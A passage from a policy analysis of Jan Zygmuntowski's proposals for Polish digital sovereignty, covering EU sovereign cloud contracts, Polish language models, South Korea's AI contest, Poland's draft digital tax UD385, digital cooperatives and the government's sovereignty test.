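| Post Telecom (Luxembourg) | OVHcloud, CleverCloud | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT (Germany) | None | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway (France) | None | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus (Belgium) | S3NS, Clarence, Mistral | SEAL-2 |

No American company won a contract in its own name, so he was partly right. But S3NS is a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud. Thales controls it, according to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026). The Proximus group uses an environment built on Google Cloud technology but operated only by EU companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). The Commission concluded that non-European technology can meet the minimum level under strict conditions.

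This arrangement makes it harder for an American court to reach the data, because Google doesn't run the service. It offers less protection if Google or the US government cuts off software updates. The effect of a Polish scheme would therefore depend heavily on the minimum SEAL level it required, which Zygmuntowski doesn't specify. At SEAL-2, Poland could accept Google's technology run by a European operator, but SEAL-3 would probably rule it out.

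A SEAL rating also favours European suppliers in general, not Polish ones in particular. No Polish company was among the winners, and EU procurement law generally forbids a Polish office to choose a Polish bidder over a French one on grounds of nationality. The contract is worth about 30 million euros a year for six years, shared among four groups of suppliers. It is useful to them as a reference but too small to build an industry.

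### The EU's sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026, the day after Zygmuntowski's interview appeared, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The proposal is part of a "technological sovereignty package" that also includes a second Chips Act, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives a diagnosis similar to his. It puts EU providers' share of the European cloud market at 29% in 2017 and 15% in 2022, with no growth since. Three non-EU hyperscalers hold over 70%. Given these figures, his "achievable" target of winning back 20 to 30% of the Polish market is ambitious. If the local alternatives he has in mind are Polish firms, reaching it would give them a larger share at home than all EU providers together have across the EU.

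The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and introduce a single framework for rating cloud sovereignty. Each member state would assess its risks and decide what level each public service needs. Public buyers could give credit for value added in the EU and buy jointly. These measures are close to Zygmuntowski's proposals for certification and joint purchasing, but he would also set rules for state-controlled companies such as Orlen. The Commission would admit companies from partner countries if they met the required level, but this resembles the "trusted partners" category he calls sabotage.

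The proposal has been criticized from both sides. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, sets out the objections of CCIA, an industry association whose members include Amazon and Google. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and her co-author Zuzanna Warso expect the proposal to preserve the status quo. They argue that the Commission describes dependence as a question of sovereignty but handles it as an information security risk, and that the legal test of preserving "public order" is too narrow. The proposal's effect would depend largely on national risk assessments. If a Polish government rated few services as sensitive, it could leave most purchasing as it is, so the political will that Zygmuntowski finds lacking in Warsaw would still be necessary.

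Parliament and the member states must both still approve the Act, which was in progress on 18 November 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Industry executives report that governments and regulated industries have already begun to consider sovereignty when they award cloud contracts, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which cites Reuters.

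### Bielik, PLLuM and the "Polish AI" voucher

Zygmuntowski's AI proposals start with demand. In the 2025 statistics he cites, only 8.7% of Polish firms used AI, up from just under 6%. He proposes a "Polish AI" voucher that small and medium-sized firms could spend on buying and installing tools based on Polish models. He names Bielik, from the SpeakLeash community, and PLLuM, from public research institutions. The voucher would bring these models paying users and keep public money from subsidising imported AI.

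The development ministry (Ministerstwo Rozwoju i Technologii) prefers a broader programme. It plans a pilot called AI for Business, which would help a firm identify a need, choose and test a tool, and install it with financial support. Vouchers are one component, and the ministry hasn't ruled out a more direct subsidy for Polish AI later. The ministry's design seems better for a firm that doesn't yet know what it would use AI for, since a voucher alone can pay for a tool that nobody uses.

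The ministry also plans a catalogue of Polish suppliers of AI tools, whereas Zygmuntowski's voucher requires a Polish model. A Warsaw company that builds an accounting assistant on an American model could presumably enter the catalogue but would not qualify for his voucher. Its customers would still depend partly on the American provider, though more of the money would stay in Poland. His voucher has a legal problem, because the EU's general exemptions for subsidies don't cover aid that obliges the recipient to use national products. A voucher for any openly available model that performs well in Polish would be easier to defend legally, and Bielik and PLLuM could compete for it.

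Polish models would have a fair chance on some tasks. Bielik's developers, Ociepa and colleagues, found in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) that it outperformed many models two to six times its size on Polish tests. In a 600-question test of Polish language and culture by Dadas and colleagues (2025), Bielik and PLLuM did well for their size, but the best commercial models scored higher and have improved quickly since. A small Polish model may be the sensible choice for sorting letters or summarising documents on an office's own computers, but it can't replace a leading model for long programming or research tasks.

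The models are also less Polish than the voucher's name suggests. Bielik 11B is based on a model by the French company Mistral, and the first PLLuM models were based on models from Meta and Mistral. Building on existing models saved a great deal of computing power. The original companies can't switch the Polish versions off, because the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded.

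Better Polish data could narrow the gap. In *Embedding European values in data governance* (2021), Zygmuntowski, Laura Zoboli and Paul Nemitz argued for "public data commons", in which a public institution manages pooled data and grants access on terms that serve the public. Such an institution could open Polish archives or medical data to domestic AI researchers and set conditions for foreign companies. Zygmuntowski doesn't include data commons among his 2025 recommendations, although they would address his complaint about "paying twice" more directly than the voucher does.

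### The South Korean contest

Zygmuntowski praises South Korea for combining subsidies with competition. Its "sovereign AI" programme began with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. The government evaluates them every six months and drops the weakest. The last two teams are to receive full support.

In the first evaluation, in January 2026, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, while Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated. The government found that Naver Cloud had used components from a Chinese model and so had not met the requirement to develop its own. The government then reopened a place, which went to the start-up Motif Technologies.

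Naver's elimination supports his claim that the state can withdraw money from a national champion, since he calls Naver the "Korean Google". But the rule that eliminated Naver would probably also disqualify Bielik 11B and the first PLLuM models. Poland would have to choose between requiring models trained from scratch, which cost much more, and accepting models built on foreign ones. Poland also lacks five industrial groups able to compete, and Zygmuntowski doesn't propose a Polish version of the contest.

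The European Commission has chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*. If the consortium succeeds, Polish developers could adapt its model as they have adapted Mistral's.

### Several suppliers or domestic ones

The Polish Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications (PIIT), which represents the industry, offers an alternative strategy. In *Jak zbudować strategiczną suwerenność technologiczną w obszarze AI unikając autarkii*, Krzemińska and Stokalski (2026) define exposure as the probability of losing a technology multiplied by the cost of replacing it, and say that sovereignty increases as exposure falls. They think Poland cannot become fully self-sufficient because it lacks the chip industry, capital and market size. They recommend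 keeping control of data, using open standards and buying from several suppliers, with domestic computing power as a reserve for crises. They complain that the public debate ignores what sovereignty costs.

Zygmuntowski also rejects self-sufficiency, so the warning about autarky doesn't refute him. The complaint about costs applies to him more directly, because he lists seven costs of dependence but doesn't estimate what his cloud plan would cost. PIIT wants a commercial data market, which it considers at least as important as open data, while Zygmuntowski proposes a data commons run by a public institution.

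Relying on several suppliers offers less protection when they may all fail for the same reason. If two suppliers each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing both is 0.25% if the failures are unrelated, but 5% if both would fail only because of the same order from Washington.

This risk became real on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The episode supports Zygmuntowski's argument better than the CLOUD Act does, because encryption and European data centres offer no protection when a service is withdrawn.

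The interruption is weaker evidence for a specifically Polish model. It lasted 19 days, and a firm that needed Anthropic's best model could not have done the same work with Bielik. A Polish company would have coped best with software that let it switch models and a capable open model running on computers in Poland or elsewhere in the EU. That is PIIT's strategy with the added condition that at least one supplier be beyond the US government's control. Zygmuntowski's plan for domestic computing power would help to meet that condition, whether the model was developed in Kraków or Paris.

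## Taxes, cooperatives and other industrial policy, and the government's response

Zygmuntowski's cloud and AI proposals belong to a wider industrial policy. In April 2026 seven members of parliament put many of his recommendations to the government in parliamentary question 16665, and the ministries' answers show how far each has got. Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski draws the recommendations from a survey of nine tools that other states have used:

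| Tool | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export specialisation | Sell what large markets already import | Singapore's games industry |
| Locality as a resource | Compete through culture and local business ties | South Korea's Naver, co-creator of the Line app |
| Competitive selection | Create rivals to monopolists | South Korea's AI contest |
| Digital cooperatives | Keep control and profits with the members | CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle couriers |
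| Public infrastructure and open source | Cut costs and improve security | Brazil's payment system Pix |
| Certification and public procurement | Shape the market through state demand | Paris region schools leaving Microsoft |
| Digital tax | Protect the market and raise revenue | France, Spain |
| Limits on smartphones and social media | Reduce demand and data collection | Australia's ban for under-16s |
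| Nationalisation | Take control of critical companies | The forced sale of TikTok's US business |

Pix is the most impressive example. Brazil's central bank made the larger financial institutions join and kept the service free for consumers, and Pix had over 170 million users within five years. The nationalisation example is weak, because TikTok's US business went to private investors. Zygmuntowski doesn't recommend nationalisation for Poland, but he does want the state to press the largest e-commerce platforms into joint ventures, as the United States did with TikTok. Poland has much less leverage, partly because the EU sets its customs duties.

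### Import substitution before exports

A country can shrink its digital deficit by replacing imports or by selling more abroad. Zygmuntowski thinks a combination works best, but he wants Poland to focus more on import substitution, with higher barriers around its home market. He argues that Poland is too late to gain the advantage that early exporters had, and that its own market is now large enough to attract technology entrepreneurs.

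A better reason, based on his figures, is that doubling Poland's digital exports would improve the balance by 2.8 billion zloty, as much as replacing just 6% of its imports. Even if exports are several times higher than he estimates, there is more room to improve the balance by replacing imports.

The usual objection is that protected firms stay small and inefficient. It applies strongly to software, which is expensive to write and almost free to copy, so a firm that sells only in Poland spreads its costs over far fewer customers than Google does. Spotify, which accounts for most of the Swedish exports Zygmuntowski admires, grew by selling abroad. His bibliography includes a 1985 article by the economist Anne Krueger, who argued that export promotion had served developing countries better than import substitution.

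He also ranks products by how hard they are to copy. Food ordering, transport, travel, payments and education are the easiest, while advertising is the hardest. But none of the easiest products is among the three largest imports, so replacing them would do little for the deficit.

### EZD RP, his model of success

Zygmuntowski's main example of a Polish success is EZD RP, a system that public offices use to manage documents electronically. It began in 2011 as a pilot in the provincial office in Podlasie, in north-eastern Poland, and spread to other provinces, central government and local authorities. More than 1,300 institutions now use it. He attributes its success to the willingness to run a pilot, its base at the state research institute NASK, EU funding, steady adaptation to users' needs, and a legal duty to keep records electronically, which guaranteed demand.

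The example shows that the Polish state can develop software and keep a project going through several changes of government. It also shows that this is slow, since after 14 years the system had 47,000 active users, about 36 per institution, out of a planned 300,000.

EZD RP is weaker evidence about import substitution. It replaced paper files and separate purchases from commercial suppliers, and Zygmuntowski doesn't show that those suppliers were foreign. A government can also require its offices to use a program, but it can't require shops to advertise on a Polish platform. Zygmuntowski also mentions BLIK, the mobile payment system that Polish banks created. It is a closer model because customers chose it over international cards.

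### What the 20–30% target would achieve

In the short term, Zygmuntowski wants to keep 20 to 30% of spending on advertising, cloud services and e-commerce in Poland. These categories make up 84% of the 47.9 billion zloty of imports in his figures, or about 40 billion. If the target applies to imports, Poland would keep about 8 to 12 billion zloty a year, or 18 to 27% of the deficit.

That assumption matters because he states the target in two ways. In some places it is a share of spending to keep at home, and in his recommendations it is a share of the whole market that local alternatives should "win back". In e-commerce, the second target might already be met, since Poland's largest online marketplace, Allegro, is Polish.

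The gain is also small compared with the growth he predicts. If digital imports grow by 16 to 23% a year, they rise by about 8 to 11 billion zloty in one year, so meeting the target would offset roughly one year's growth.

His plan is most realistic for cloud services, where the state can buy from existing Polish providers. For advertising, he proposes investment in new social media and advertising systems, limits on social media use, and rules requiring public institutions to buy local advertising that doesn't rely on profiling. He also hopes that media agencies and private firms will change their habits voluntarily. But most advertising money is private and is spent where the audience is, so the rules for public institutions would affect only a small part of it.

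### From the 2020 tax proposal to bill UD385

Zygmuntowski has worked on a digital tax since his 2020 Instrat paper with K. Chojecka and S. A. Roy. A tax on revenue is harder to avoid than a tax on profit, because a company can book its profits in a tax haven.

Zygmuntowski now uses figures from a later Instrat study, *Opodatkowanie działalności cyfrowej*, in which Miazga and Hetmański (2025) designed two versions of the tax for the digital ministry. The broad version would charge 3 to 6% on targeted advertising, the transfer of user data, and platforms that connect users, such as marketplaces. The narrow version would charge 5 to 7.5% on targeted advertising alone. Zygmuntowski recommends the broad version at a higher rate, which he says would raise up to 6.2 billion zloty in 2030. He wants all the revenue to go into a fund for Polish digital alternatives.

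The digital ministry chose the broad base and the lowest rate. Its draft law, UD385, published on 31 July 2026, would impose a 3% tax on companies or groups with more than 1 billion euros of worldwide revenue and 25 million zloty of taxable revenue in Poland. The minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the rate part of a compromise, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji chce nowego podatku. Budżet ma zyskać na nim miliardy* (2026). The tax would not cover cloud services or, presumably, AI chatbot subscriptions.

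The draft *Ustawa o podatku rekompensującym od niektórych usług* (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2026) would let companies subtract their Polish corporate income tax from the new tax. Miazga and Hetmański give the example of two firms that each earn 1 billion zloty in Poland. The local firm pays 38 million in corporate tax, while the foreign firm reports its profit elsewhere and pays nothing. A 3% digital tax comes to 30 million for each. The local firm has already paid more than that, so it would owe nothing more, while the foreign firm would pay 30 million. The deduction would help Allegro, whose revenue exceeds the worldwide threshold.

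Companies could also subtract their research costs and everything they spend on fixed assets in Poland from the tax, until it reaches zero. This fits badly with Zygmuntowski's aims, because Google could apparently cancel a tax bill of 60 million zloty by spending the same amount on a Polish data centre, which would expand the cloud business he thinks Poland relies on too much.

The ministry's impact assessment (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, *Ocena skutków regulacji*, 2026) forecasts that the tax will raise 1.7 billion zloty in 2027 and 3.1 billion in 2030. These forecasts look high. France has charged the same rate since 2019 and collected 680 million euros in 2023, about 0.024% of its GDP. The Polish forecast for 2027 is about 0.04% of GDP, although Poland spends less on digital products relative to its economy.

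Part of the explanation may be that the ministry based its forecast on the Instrat study. Miazga and Hetmański lacked data on commissions, so they counted the entire revenue of e-commerce companies, whereas UD385 would tax only commissions and other fees. The 2030 forecast is also almost exactly half of the 6.2 billion that Zygmuntowski cites, as one would expect from halving a 6% rate without allowing for the new deductions.

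The bill's stated aims include support for domestic technology. But the ministry assigns all the revenue to the state budget and expects no effect on spending, so it has not budgeted for the fund Zygmuntowski wants.

### Whether the tax works like a tariff

Zygmuntowski says a digital tax works like a customs barrier because foreign companies must either accept a lower margin or raise their prices, which makes local firms more competitive. However, the tax protects local firms only if foreign companies raise their prices, in which case Polish customers pay it.

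There is good evidence that large platforms pass such taxes on. Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by 3% in 2019, after France introduced its 3% tax. Google added surcharges of 5% to advertising bills in Austria and 2% in Britain, equal to the tax in each country. In France and Spain, where the tax is 3%, it added 2%.

The ministry still says that global companies have margins of up to 40% and can absorb the tax, and that experience in France and Spain doesn't show them widely passing costs on to smaller firms. But its own revenue forecast allows for customers buying less, which makes sense only if prices rise.

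The protection would be weak in any case. Miazga and Hetmański assume that a 1% price rise reduces advertisers' demand by 1%. If Google passed on the whole 3% tax, Polish firms would buy about 3% less of its advertising, and some would advertise less instead of moving to a Polish supplier. Even a 6% tax would fall far short of shifting 20 to 30% of the market. The tax is better suited to raising money, though the shopkeepers Zygmuntowski wants to free from "platform rent" would probably pay part of it.

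### American retaliation and the bill's prospects

Zygmuntowski also sees the tax as a bargaining chip in trade talks. His example is India, which abolished its tax on online advertising in 2025 during negotiations with the Trump administration. This example is weak support for the strategy, since the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50% a few months later. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But Britain kept its tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States that year, and France, Italy, Spain and Austria have kept theirs too.

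Trump made the threat to Poland more explicit in June 2026, when he said he would put 100% tariffs on goods from countries that introduce such taxes, according to Money.pl's *100 proc. cła. Nowa groźba. Może dotyczyć też Polski* (2026). Poland exports goods worth roughly 50 billion zloty a year to the United States, many times what the tax would raise. It also relies on American troops for its defence. Gawkowski has acknowledged fears within the government about relations with Washington but denies that the tax targets the United States, according to Wprost's *Gawkowski nie odpuszcza nowego podatku* (2026). The digital ministry also stresses that Chinese platforms would pay much of the tax.

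Support for the bill within the government is uneven. In June the finance ministry was not working on a digital tax, even at the conceptual stage, according to Ministerstwo Rozwoju i Technologii's answer to question 16665. The cabinet was due to adopt the bill in the third quarter of 2026, but the 60-day consultation ran until about the end of September. On 24 September Gawkowski was still arguing that the tax need not wait for decisions on a permanent American base in Poland, according to Money.pl's *Podatek cyfrowy coraz bliżej. Wpływy zaplanowano już na 2027 rok* (2026).

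Under the draft law, the tax would start on 1 January 2027, which leaves little time for the cabinet and both houses of parliament to approve it. President Karol Nawrocki would then have to sign it. He promised during his 2025 campaign not to sign any new taxes on Poles, so whether he signs could depend on who bears the tax.

### Digital cooperatives

Zygmuntowski's most distinctive proposal is digital cooperatives, firms that sell digital products and are owned and democratically controlled by their users, workers or other members. He wants them to replace "sharing economy" platforms, which he calls predatory employers. A cooperative can keep commissions in the local economy and give drivers or couriers a say in their pay.

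His examples show that the model works on a modest scale. Seventy cooperatives in five EU countries, and others in Britain, Australia and Canada, use CoopCycle's shared software. The Mobility Factory provides a common booking system for car-sharing cooperatives, but it covers only 250 electric cars across Europe. Fairbnb.coop, a holiday rental platform, gives half its commission to local projects.

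Under his plan, the state would give investment grants to 100 local governments, which would put the money into new cooperatives as founding members. He calls this a "public–cooperative partnership" and would pay for it from an EU fund for digital development that Poland has been slow to spend.

The plan makes economic sense for taxis and food delivery. A customer in Lublin needs drivers in Lublin, so a cooperative can become useful in one city without matching Uber's size worldwide. Social networks and search engines don't have this advantage. The cooperatives would still need enough money to withstand a price war like the one he says Uber waged for years. They would also need to share software, because 100 towns could not each afford to build and maintain a good app.

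Zygmuntowski heads PLZ, a cooperative in this field, so he has an interest in public support for the sector he is assessing.

The government has offered digital cooperatives little support. Deputy digital minister Standerski (2026) wrote in answer to question 16665 that local government organisations had discussed the cooperatives and reported no need for special support. This is a problem for a plan that relies on local governments as founders. The digital ministry is still considering whether to help. The development ministry has no fund specifically for digital cooperatives, but they can apply to its general programmes.

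### The spending audit, Mastodon and open source

Zygmuntowski wants an audit of all public spending on digital products, followed by permanent monitoring. He complains that the state leaves hospitals to choose their own systems, which fragments purchasing and raises costs. More than 450 hospitals have used software from Asseco, a Polish company, so an audit of foreign suppliers alone would miss some of the lock-in.

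The digital ministry has carried out a survey instead. In March 2026 it asked public bodies how much they depended on particular products in 13 areas of software, how much they spent on commercial programs, and whether they would consider switching. Standerski reports that over 600 replied, mostly local authorities and central offices. The survey is useful, but Poland has almost 2,500 municipalities alone, and a voluntary survey can't establish what the state spends or how much of it goes abroad. The results will go to a team that the minister set up in April to recommend trials of open-source software.

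Zygmuntowski also proposes a government server for Mastodon, an open-source social network made up of independently run servers. Ministries and state companies would have to post there but could also stay on commercial platforms. This would give the state a channel that no foreign owner could close, though most of its audience would remain elsewhere. The ministry is examining the technical, financial and legal possibilities.

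In June 2026 Zygmuntowski announced SPOIWO, an alliance to promote open-source software and public access to taxpayer-funded programs. He welcomed the government's open-source team but said progress was coming "too slowly and too late", according to Polskie Radio.

### Tusk's sovereignty test and Zygmuntowski's influence

On 2 June 2026, Prime Minister Tusk announced a "sovereignty test" for large government technology purchases, in the speech in which he repeated Zygmuntowski's deficit figures. Polskie Radio reported that the test would apply to contracts above 5 million zloty and infrastructure projects above 15 million. Officials would check whether a project creates a strategic dependency and whether Poland keeps control of its systems and data. Existing bodies, including the government's digitisation committee, would oversee the test and publish annual reports, which should show whether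 the test has changed or stopped any purchases.

Zygmuntowski has influenced the debate. The members of parliament cited his text in question 16665 and asked about his proposals for an audit, cooperatives, an AI voucher, a Mastodon server and an institute for computer games. His effect on government policy is harder to show. On games, for example, the ministries pointed to existing programmes and the Creative Industries Institute but did not promise a new body.

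The tax is closest to adoption, but the idea predates his 2025 text. Biejat, Buż and colleagues (2020) had already proposed a digital tax and a fund for digital technologies in *projekt ustawy o podatku od niektórych usług cyfrowych i Funduszu Technologii Cyfrowych*. Gawkowski, then an opposition member of parliament, also signed the bill. Zygmuntowski's Instrat paper dates from the same year, but there is no evidence that it inspired the bill.

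The sovereignty test resembles Zygmuntowski's proposal to certify digital products but has a different goal. Tusk credited his advisory Future Council with the idea of making technological sovereignty a state priority, and said that Poland should at least be able to choose between competing suppliers. A ministry that could switch from Microsoft to Google might therefore satisfy Tusk, but Zygmuntowski would still consider it dependent.
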